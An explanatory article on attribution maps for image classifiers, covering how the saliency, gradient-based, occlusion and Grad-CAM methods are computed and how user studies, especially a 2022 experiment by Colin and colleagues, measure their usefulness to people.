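# How useful attribution methods are to people: experiments on saliency, gradient and occlusion explanations

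## Attribution maps and the question of their use to people

An attribution method gives each part of an input a number for its importance to a model's output. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw those numbers over it as a heatmap, called an attribution map or, in many papers, a saliency map. Such maps are among the most common tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, put the citations of Grad-CAM, one attribution method, at more than 20,000. Popularity with researchers is little evidence that people do anything better with a map than without one. Since 2016, several dozen publications have reported experiments that test this.

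An image classifier is a model, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and computes a number, called the class score, for each category it can report. The category with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A photograph might get 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky", but these scores don't show whether the muzzle, the ears or something behind the animal produced them.

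The best-known illustration comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who deliberately trained a bad classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. When such a classifier mistakes a husky in the snow for a wolf, a good attribution map highlights the snow and not the dog, so a viewer can guess what went wrong.

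An attribution map usually explains the score of a single class, while people often have a comparison in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights fur texture, which may well distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but have no bearing on why the image is classified as a dog rather than a cat. A map also shows only locations, whereas concept-based explanations name or illustrate the visual feature that a model responds to.

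### Faithful, plausible, useful

People who call an attribution map "good" may mean any of three things. The differences among them are hard to notice in the wolf picture because the snow map is so easy to read.

An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines this strictly, requiring an explanation to mark every image region that substantially influences the output and no other region. If a classifier relies only on the snow in a photo of a dog, a map that covers the snow and half the dog fails this standard. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) doubt that any method will meet so strict a standard. They argue that an explanation loses information because it approximates the model's reasoning, so it is always possible to find an input where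 the two diverge. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Their paper is about language models, but it also covers heatmaps and identifies their underlying assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. A heatmap gives each pixel one number, so it cannot show that a classifier responds to snow only when a dark shape stands in front of it.

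Or they may mean that the map is plausible, that is, convincing to a human viewer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. It also notes that researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the highlights with regions that people marked, or by asking people directly. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for instance, 65 graduate students rated on five-point scales whether a map gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Neither question has a right answer, so the ratings record the students' impressions.

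The remaining sense is usefulness, meaning that a person does some task better with the map than without it. Usefulness depends on the task and the person as much as on the map.

In the earlier example of the husky in the snow, the snow map is faithful, but it looks absurd to a viewer who expects a wolf detector to respond to wolves, and it would score poorly on a metric that rewards plausibility. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that a faithful explanation of a model that reasons implausibly will itself be implausible. The map is very useful to an engineer deciding whether to release the classifier, but for somebody who only wants to know what animal is in the photograph, it is at most a reason to ignore the classifier.

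An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in an image, would highlight the dog's silhouette and produce a map that looks sensible. But the filter doesn't use the classifier, so the map carries no information about it. An engineer who trusted the map could release a classifier that detects snow instead of dogs.

Less obviously, a map can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, so they overrule the model when it is wrong and their accuracy goes up, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that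 a list of all of a network's parameters would be a complete and entirely faithful explanation that no user could understand.

So a gain in a user's performance is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, and a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee such a gain. Which property matters depends on what is at stake. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, even if the judge is satisfied with it.

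### Who uses the maps, and for what

The possible users are roughly lay people, domain experts such as radiologists or botanists, and the developers who build and check models. They differ in what they know and how much time they have. A clinician making a decision at a bedside has seconds for an explanation, while a scientist looking for patterns in a large dataset may spend hours on one.

The experiments do not cover these groups evenly. In Müller's review of 68 user studies from 52 publications, at least 61.8% of the studies recruited lay people, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Another 16.2% gave no information about their participants, who were presumably lay people too. Domain experts took part in 8.8% of the studies and AI experts in 5.9%. Much of the evidence about tools for developers and doctors therefore comes from studies of lay people.

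Müller also sorts the studies by what participants have to think about. In AI-focused tasks, they predict the model's output, say whether it will be right, or find its bias. In image-focused tasks, they use the model as an aid to answer a question about the image itself, such as which bird species it shows or whether a tumour is present. Of the studies, 54.4% used AI-focused tasks, 39.7% used image-focused tasks, and the rest used both. Earlier writers had called AI-focused tasks "proxy tasks" and warned against them because their results can differ from results on the decision people actually have to make. Müller kept them in the review, arguing that finding out what a model does is the real job of developers and of people who check vision systems for safety. That seems right, as long as success in one kind of task isn't taken as success in the other.

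The snow map helps people understand what the classifier is doing, but it hardly helps them decide whether an image shows a wolf. Image-focused tasks also carry their own risk of over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A neat heatmap on the animal's face could make a wrong label more persuasive.

Many AI-focused experiments measure simulatability, the degree to which a person can predict a model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a basic test of it called forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and has to give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, if a classifier labels a husky in the snow as a wolf, the correct response is "wolf", and a person who answers "husky" fails the test.

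Showing the explanation during the test can give away the classifier's answer. If a method's maps were red all over for "wolf" and blue all over for "husky", people could predict every output perfectly and learn nothing about the snow. Colin and colleagues avoid this by showing maps only while participants study the model's behaviour. The participants, whom they call meta-predictors, then try to predict the model's output on new images without maps. Their measure, Utility, is the accuracy of people trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of people trained without them, combined over training sessions, so a value of 1 means no gain.

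### What psychophysics contributes

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates measurable properties of a stimulus to what people perceive. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (2020) describes the basic premise of the modern field as testing whether a viewer can detect a stimulus, identify it or tell it from another. Experimenters infer what a person perceives from many small responses instead of asking for an opinion. *PsyPhy* (2016) describes a forced-choice design, in which the observer must pick one of a fixed set of alternatives and the experimenter analyzes the average accuracy at each level of the stimulus, along with the response time if it was recorded.

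Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A physychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, carried this over to attribution maps. Their participants saw photographs of faces and pressed a button for anger, happiness or "I don't know". For every face, an attribution method ranked the pixels by their importance to an emotion-recognition model, and the screen showed only the top-ranked pixels, rising in ten steps from 5% of the image to 60%. The steps were roughly logarithmic because perceived strength grows approximately with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. Each person had 300 short trials, with five faces for each combination of two emotions, three methods and ten steps. The experimenters planned for about ten minutes per person, and 62 people took part.

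Varying the share of pixels shown in controlled steps matters because one method can do better than another only at intermediate levels. With very few pixels, almost no one can recognise the expression, whichever method chose them, and at 60% every participant recognised it. An experiment at a single level might easily have missed any difference between methods, and its author might have concluded that the choice of method has no effect.

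Accuracy is the main measure in this literature. In Müller's review, 77.9% of the studies used it, while 14.7% used solution time. Solution time adds information that accuracy doesn't capture. Biessmann and Refiano reason that an intuitive explanation should lead to fast and accurate decisions, while a long pause suggests that the viewer is still working the explanation out. But speed has to be interpreted alongside accuracy, because a person can also be fast by copying a wrong prediction.

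What an experiment can show depends on the conditions it compares. The face experiment compared the plain gradient (the method of Simonyan and colleagues, which papers often call "Saliency"), layerwise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. It had no baseline condition, such as one in which random pixels appeared first, so it can rank the three methods but cannot show how much any of them adds. Each participant also saw the same faces under all three methods, so recognising a face once could help later. The random order of trials spreads that advantage across the methods but does not remove it. Colin and colleagues, by contrast, assigned each participant to only one condition.

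In Müller's review, 47 of the 68 studies compared people who saw a map with people who saw none. This comparison can't show whether the map's information about the model helped, because any bright patch on a picture might make people look harder or take the task more seriously. A control map, which is a heatmap made from the image alone without the model, tests for this. If it helps as much as the real map, the information about the model was not what helped. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) uses a simple control map to audit maps of mammograms. It subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the image from a slightly blurred one and keeps the positive values, which leaves the small spots that stand out from their surroundings.

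### Where the question came from

In 2017 researchers had many methods for interpreting models but little agreement on how to judge them. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed judging explanations by the purpose they serve, and they sorted evaluations into three types by how closely each tests that purpose. An application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Because this is slow and expensive, researchers can instead use a human-grounded evaluation, such as forward simulation, which keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it enough for lay people. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a computed score as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

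Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such scores most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated, for immature methods, and for cases where an experiment would be unethical. Their main rule was that a paper's claim should match its evaluation. For example, a claim that a method helps doctors needs evidence from a task close to one that doctors do.

Colin and colleagues surveyed work on attribution methods for their NeurIPS 2022 experiment, which tested six methods on 1,150 participants. They found that researchers mainly compared methods by scores computed without participants. One kind of score measures how well a map overlaps with regions that human annotators marked beforehand. The other measures faithfulness, commonly by removing the pixels the map ranks as most important and recording how far the class score drops. Researchers can compute either score overnight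 on thousands of images, without anyone trying to use the maps.

User studies have since become more common, but they have critics too. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, accept that only tests with people can show whether an explanation informs people. But they object that researchers reuse questionable protocols or invent new ones for each paper, so the findings are hard to compare and often contradict one another. They want to test the parts of an explanation separately, with mainly algorithmic checks for the procedure that computes the numbers and user studies for how those numbers are presented to people in a particular setting. Otherwise, if a heatmap failed to help people in a user study, researchers would not know whether the numbers were wrong or the picture was hard to read.

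## How the six maps are computed

Of the six attribution methods that Colin and colleagues tested, one, Occlusion, covers part of the image and records how far the class score falls. The other five, plain gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, all use the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when an input changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "wolf" by 0.03, the gradient at that pixel is about 3. Backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, computes the gradients for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network.

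A classifier's last step, called softmax, turns the raw scores of all the classes into probabilities that add up to 1. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw scores because the probability of "wolf" can rise just because the score for "husky" falls. Colin and colleagues also used raw scores.

### Plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it in the close neighbourhood of any one image, and the gradients are the weights of that function. The map is

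$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

where *S* is the score of the chosen class and *x*ᵢⱼₖ is the value of colour channel *k* in the pixel at row *i* and column *j*. A program runs the image through the network, backpropagates from the score to the pixels and drops the signs. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue, and the program keeps the largest. Gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 become 0.5.

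The user has to choose little besides the class. Colin and colleagues describe the method as the "norm" of the gradient but don't specify how they merged the three colours. The map has a separate number for every pixel, so its resolution matches the image's. A high number means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. It doesn't necessarily mean that the pixel contributed a lot to the score.

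### Gradient times Input

Gradient times Input is an attempt to measure contribution. It multiplies each gradient by the value of the input itself:

$$A_i = x_i \times \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here *i* runs over all the values in the image, and the program adds up the three results for each pixel. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear score. If S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and both inputs are 1, the contributions are 3 and −2, and they add up to the score of 1.

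Shrikumar and colleagues kept the gradient's sign in the method, although they masked negative contributions in their pictures. The appendix of Colin and colleagues prints the formula with an unsigned gradient, which would give 3 and 2 in the linear example, turning evidence against a class into evidence for it. The program they ran may not have matched this formula, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

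The method has no settings to choose, but it implicitly compares every input with zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. If zero stands for black, a black pixel always gets a score of zero. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, where the map will never highlight the ball. They also warn that the multiplication can copy edges from the photograph into the map, so a crisp outline may come from the photograph alone and not from the classifier. The map again scores each pixel separately.

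Gradient times Input scores can also jump after a small change in the input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output is 0 and the method gives 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but the slope is 1, so the method gives 10.1.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, began with properties that they thought any attribution method should have. One of them, which they call sensitivity, concerns an input and a reference input that differ in a single feature and get different scores. That feature must then get a number other than zero. Plain gradient violates this, and so does Gradient times Input. Their replacement is

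$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where *x′* is the reference input, or baseline, which is often a black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, the photograph fades in from the baseline. In practice a program makes a series of these half-faded images, computes the gradients for each, averages them, and multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value.

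The resulting numbers add up to the score of the photograph minus the score of the baseline. This property, called completeness, lets the user check the computation, since a sum that is clearly off means there were too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%. Colin and colleagues used 80 points, a baseline of zero, and the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at neighbouring points to approximate the integral more closely than a plain sum.

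The baseline is harder to choose. A baseline of zero is a black image only if black is still zero after preprocessing. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from each image before training their network, so for that network an input of zeros would be the average image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, lists other common baselines, including the mean of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. Black pixels get no attribution under a black baseline, just as with Gradient times Input, but could get a great deal under a white one.

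The map has one signed number per pixel, or one per colour channel before merging. The sign can add information. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative numbers inside lesions and positive ones at their edges, and concluded that the network relied on the boundary of the lesion.

### SmoothGrad

Maps made with plain gradient tend to look like static, with bright specks scattered over the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient itself fluctuates between images that look the same. They moved a photograph a very short way in the space of possible images, too little for anyone to see a difference and too little to change the classification. The gradients at a single pixel nevertheless changed sharply along the way. If so, the gradient at one exact image is partly an accident, and an average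 over similar images should be more informative:

$$SG(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S(x + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial x}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A program adds random noise to every pixel, computes the gradients, repeats this *n* times with fresh noise and averages the results. It averages across noisy copies of the image rather than across neighbouring pixels, so the map still varies from one pixel to the next.

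The user chooses the number of samples and the standard deviation σ of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged both by eye, because nobody knew what a correct map would look like. Colin and colleagues took 80 samples and σ = 0.2, the top of the recommended range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, making them brighter than white or darker than black, and that these samples put noise back into the map.

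Participants see colours rather than numbers, so two experiments that use the same formula could show them quite different pictures, depending on how the map is drawn. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures of everyday photographs by dropping the signs of the gradients. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball". They also found that a few pixels with extreme gradients can leave the rest of the map almost black, so they cap the values at the 99th percentile.

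### Occlusion

Occlusion hides part of an image to see whether the classifier still gives the same answer. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, one of the network's internal filters responded most strongly to lettering on the car, but covering a wheel hurt the classification more than covering the lettering did.

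Colin and colleagues compute the drop in the raw score:

$$O_P = S(x) - S(x \text{ with patch } P \text{ set to } 0)$$

The program scores the intact image, blanks out one patch, scores the image again and assigns the difference to that patch. It then repeats this at the next position. The method doesn't need gradients or access to the model's internals.

The user chooses the patch size, the step between positions and the fill colour. In the 2022 experiment, the patch size and the step were each one tenth of the image size, so about 100 patches covered the image without overlapping, and each map took about 100 extra runs of the network. Every pixel in a patch gets the same number, so the map is coarse. At this setting, a classifier that relies on a thin leaf vein could produce the same map as one that relies on the tissue around it. Blank squares are also rare in real photographs, and Sundararajan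 and colleagues caution that altering pixels may lower the score simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered image.

### One function, several answers

These methods can differ widely even on a function with a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Suppose that x is the amount of snow in a photograph and f is the score for "wolf". More snow raises the score until x = 1, and then has no effect. At x = 2, the photograph has twice as much snow as it takes to reach the maximum score.

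| Method | Calculation at x = 2 | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | slope at 2 | 0 | Would slightly more or less snow change the score? |
| Gradient times Input | 2 × 0 | 0 | What would the snow contribute if the slope at 2 held all the way down to 0? |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 2 × average slope from 0 to 2 = 2 × 0.5 | 1 | How much of the rise in the score, from no snow to this much, belongs to the snow? |
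| Occlusion | f(2) − f(0) | 1 | How far would the score fall without the snow? |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | average slope around 2 | about 0.16 | How strongly does the score depend on snow in similar photographs? |

SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy samples. The slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, so the average equals the share of samples that fall below 1. The samples are normally distributed around x = 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so the expected share is about 16%, or about 13 of 80 samples. With a standard deviation of 0.4 (20% of the range from 0 to 2), the result would shrink from about 0.16 to about 0.006, so whether the snow shows up at all depends largely on the noise setting.

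All of these numbers are correct. An engineer who sees plain gradient's zero as a dark patch on a heatmap could easily conclude that the classifier ignores snow, but that would misinterpret what the gradient measures. The methods mostly agree where the function is still rising. At x = 0.5, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion all give 0.5.

Integrated Gradients and Occlusion agree here only because there is a single input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe a small network with two inputs that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). If both inputs are 1, as if there were enough snow on each side of the photograph, the score is 1. Covering either side leaves the score at 1, so Occlusion assigns zero to both. The gradients are also zero. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives each side 0.5. An Occlusion map with small patches can therefore stay blank over a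 snowy background even when the classifier depends completely on the snow, provided that any part of it is enough for the full score.

Real networks behave less neatly than this, but their maps do disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations put the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices such as the baseline and the perturbation, and they want these choices reported with every published heatmap.

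### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but it stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It was made for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image. Filters in the last of these layers tend to respond to things like parts of objects, and the grid still preserves roughly where they are. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose this layer as the best compromise between meaning and location. The formula has two parts:

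$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

*A*ᵏ is the feature map of filter *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in it. The program computes the gradient of the class score at every cell of a feature map and averages these gradients to get the filter's weight. It multiplies each feature map by its filter's weight, adds the maps, replaces negative numbers with zero, and stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph.

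Take two filters with 2-by-2 feature maps. One responded with a strength of 4 in the top left corner and has a weight of 0.5. The other responded with a strength of 2 in the bottom right corner and has a weight of −1:

$$0.5 \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} - 1 \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

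The heatmap highlights only the top left corner. The bottom right corner contained equally strong evidence against the class, but in the finished map it looks the same as the two corners where neither filter responded, so a viewer can't tell evidence against a class from no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative numbers, reasoning that they probably belong to other classes in the image, and their maps located objects less well without this step.

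Grad-CAM requires choosing a class and a layer. Selvaraju and colleagues report that maps from shallower layers are much worse at separating one class from another. The map's resolution depends on the size of the layer's feature maps. In VGG, a convolutional network common at the time, the last ones are 14 by 14, so for an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the map, blending neighbouring cells into smooth blobs without adding detail.

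Grad-CAM's maps are coarse but specific to a class. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues found that pixel-level gradient methods, by contrast, produced nearly identical pictures for different classes. They also concede that a blob over the cat does not show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, such as whether it relied on the stripes. Colin and colleagues suspect that a method helps people most when the resolution of its maps suits the size of the feature that the classifier relies on.

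### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which work differently from the networks in these papers. They cut the image into square patches and represent each as a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches.

Plain gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad carry over directly to transformers, because they require only that the score be differentiable with respect to the pixels. Occlusion carries over too, since it uses only the model's output. Grad-CAM can also be computed, though its use here is more doubtful. A program can put the patches back into their grid, treat each position in their lists of numbers as a feature map and apply the same formula. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) therefore slightly overstate the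 computational obstacle when they write in *xAI-CV*, an overview of explanation methods for computer vision, that methods of this type no longer suit vision transformers, which lack spatial convolution layers. But by the last layers, attention has mixed information from the whole image into every patch, so a bright cell may reflect something elsewhere in the photograph.

Transformers also allow methods that use the attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers. If patch A takes 0.8 of its mixture from patch B, and B took 0.5 of its own from patch C one layer earlier, this route adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to C's influence on A. Rollout does not use the class score, so it gives the same map for "wolf" as for "husky". According to Nguyen and colleagues, Chefer and colleagues argue that attention alone can mislead, and they combine the attention weights with gradients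 of the class score to obtain "relevance scores". Sundararajan and colleagues had objected to attention as an explanation in 2017, because information in a network also travels by other routes.

Multimodal models, which take in images and text and reply in text, have no fixed list of classes, so the user has to choose which output to explain. *S* in Selvaraju and colleagues' formula can be any differentiable output, and they made maps for image captions and for answers to questions about pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed each word from a translation system to the words of the original sentence, and the German "morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for this network. For a multimodal model that replies "wolf", the natural choice is the raw score of "wolf" at the point where the model produced it. The gradients then run back to both the pixels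 and the words of the question, so part of the attribution may go to the text.

Longer replies are harder to map because each word has its own score and its own map, and the model treats the words it has already written as further input. Suppose a model writes that the animal is standing in snow and then concludes that it is a wolf. An ordinary gradient for "wolf" holds the earlier sentence fixed, so it omits the snow's influence through that sentence, and the map could be nearly blank over the snow. Occlusion can include this influence if the model writes its whole reply again with the snow covered. Occlusion is also the only one of the six methods that works without access to the model's internals, although it still needs a score for the answer, or enough repeated replies to estimate how often the model says "wolf".

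## How the 2022 experiment measures usefulness

Colin and colleagues tested the six methods on three image classifiers. One separates huskies from wolves, one sorts leaves, and one sorts fox photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. They judged each method by how well its maps prepare people to predict a classifier's outputs. They chose this measure because, according to a large literature in psychology, explanations help people learn and generalise. On this view, a helpful map lets people learn a rule that also works on images they haven't seen.

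### From the practice round to the last test

Participants in the Grad-CAM group of the husky scenario find the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk and earn $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. They start with a practice round, then take a short quiz to check that they understand the instructions.

The first session begins with five training images. For each one, the participant sees the photograph, the classifier's output and the Grad-CAM map, but not the true label. For example, the first photograph might show a husky in the snow, with the output "wolf" and a map that is bright over the snow.

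She then sees seven new photographs without maps and predicts which of the two classes the classifier chose for each. She can still look back at the five training images. Two more sessions follow the same pattern. In total, she studies 15 images and predicts the output for 21. She has at most about 13 seconds per image, and less in practice because she also has to read the instructions.

If the maps have helped, she will answer "wolf" for snow and "husky" for grass, whichever animal is in the picture.

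### The errors that the design prevents

Participants don't see the maps during the test because a map can reveal the answer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) give the example of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one input. LIME's explanations include a predicted probability, so anyone who sees one during the test can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and for predicting. Some image experiments also show maps during the test, but they do so to find out whether a map helps with the image being viewed.

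Prior knowledge is a bigger problem with familiar animals. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a person who ignores it and just names the animal will predict 95% of its outputs. No map could add much to that. In the husky scenario, Colin and colleagues therefore chose images so that half of the classifier's outputs were wrong. A simplified set with one photograph of each kind shows the effect:

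| Photograph | Classifier's output | Prediction from the animal | Prediction from the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on grass | husky | right | right |
| Husky on snow | wolf | wrong | right |
| Wolf on snow | wolf | right | right |
| Wolf on grass | husky | wrong | right |

Participants who simply name the animal now do no better than chance at predicting the classifier's answer. The classifier also got half of the fox images wrong. The leaf images pose less of a problem because few lay people could name the species. Because of this choice, participants see the classifier fail far more often than it would in normal use, so their accuracy doesn't carry over to a typical set of images.

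Colin and colleagues left out the true labels because participants are always asked what the classifier answered, so they don't need them. Seeing the correct answers next to the classifier's outputs could also easily bias participants by drawing their attention back to the animals.

Each person took part in only one condition, so no one had the advantage of a second attempt. Separate groups also make the experiment easy to extend, because a researcher can test a new method by recruiting one more group and comparing it with the earlier ones. Colin and colleagues estimate that this costs about $50 per method and scenario. The comparison assumes that the new recruits resemble the earlier ones, which becomes less certain over time.

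Keeping the training images available means participants have less to remember. Without them, a participant who understood the role of the snow in the training phase might forget it a minute later, and their mistakes would be counted against the map.

One group saw a bottom-up saliency map as a control. This kind of map marks places that catch the eye because they differ from their surroundings, for instance in colour or brightness. If the gains came from extra engagement, the control group should have done better than the group without maps.

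On the huskies, the control group did slightly worse than the group without maps, with accuracies of 53.3%, 61.0% and 61.4% in the three sessions against 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is thin. The gap averages three percentage points, which chance could easily produce in groups of about 30 people, and on the leaves the control group scored one or two points higher. It is safer to conclude that seeing a heatmap did not in itself improve accuracy much. A control map can also mislead participants, for example by highlighting the dog when the classifier relies on the snow, so the group without maps is the fairer baseline.

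### Who was counted

Online workers sometimes click through a task without reading it. The practice round and the quiz catch some of them early. To catch the others, Colin and colleagues placed catch trials among the test images. Each catch trial repeats one of the session's training images, and participants can still look up the classifier's output for it. A participant who gets it wrong was therefore probably not paying attention.

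Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people, screened out 427 (37%) and calculated accuracies from the remaining 723. The three scenarios had 242, 240 and 241 of these people. Each scenario had eight conditions (the six methods, the control map and no map), with about 30 people in each.

Each accuracy figure for a single session is therefore based on roughly 210 answers, from 30 people who each saw seven images. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points if the answers are independent. One person's seven answers probably resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. A lead of three or four points in a single session is very weak evidence that one method is more useful than another.

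Excluding inattentive participants is normal practice and makes the comparison more precise, but in this design it could also bias the results. Participants see the catch trials after they start working with their maps. If a confusing method made more of them give up and click at random, the screening would remove the people it helped least, and the method would look more useful than it is. Comparing the number of exclusions across the eight conditions would be a simple way to check for this.

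### Utility

The measure compares two groups that have studied the same *K* images:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output on a new image *x*. A person who studied the *K* images with maps predicts ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*), and a person who studied them without maps predicts ψ⁽⁰⁾(*x*). The zero is a little misleading, because the second person had just as much training. *P* is the share of test images on which a prediction matches the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct.

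For Grad-CAM on the huskies, the calculation is as follows:

| Session | Images studied so far | Accuracy with Grad-CAM | Accuracy without maps | Utility-*K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39 |
| 2 | 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 85.7 / 66.2 = 1.29 |
| 3 | 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34 |

Colin and colleagues define the overall Utility as the area under the curve of these three values plotted against *K*. Their published figure for Grad-CAM, 1.34, matches the plain average of the three. The literal area, with straight lines between the points and *K* running from 5 to 15, would be 13.3. Dividing that by the width of 10 gives 1.33, which differs slightly from the average because the middle session counts twice as much as either of the others. Someone who repeats the experiment and computes the literal area will get a number that can't be compared with 1.

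A typical participant with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted about 17 of the 21 outputs, compared with about 13 for one without maps. Most of this advantage had appeared after five training images, and participants without maps had not caught up after 15.

Measuring at several points can also reveal an advantage that fades. On the leaves, the ratio for plain gradient fell from 1.19 in the first session to 1.05 in the third, partly because people without maps improved. The published Utility of 1.13 is an average, so it doesn't show this decline. For a developer with plenty of time, a map that only helps people discover a rule faster is less useful than one that reveals something they would otherwise miss, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two.

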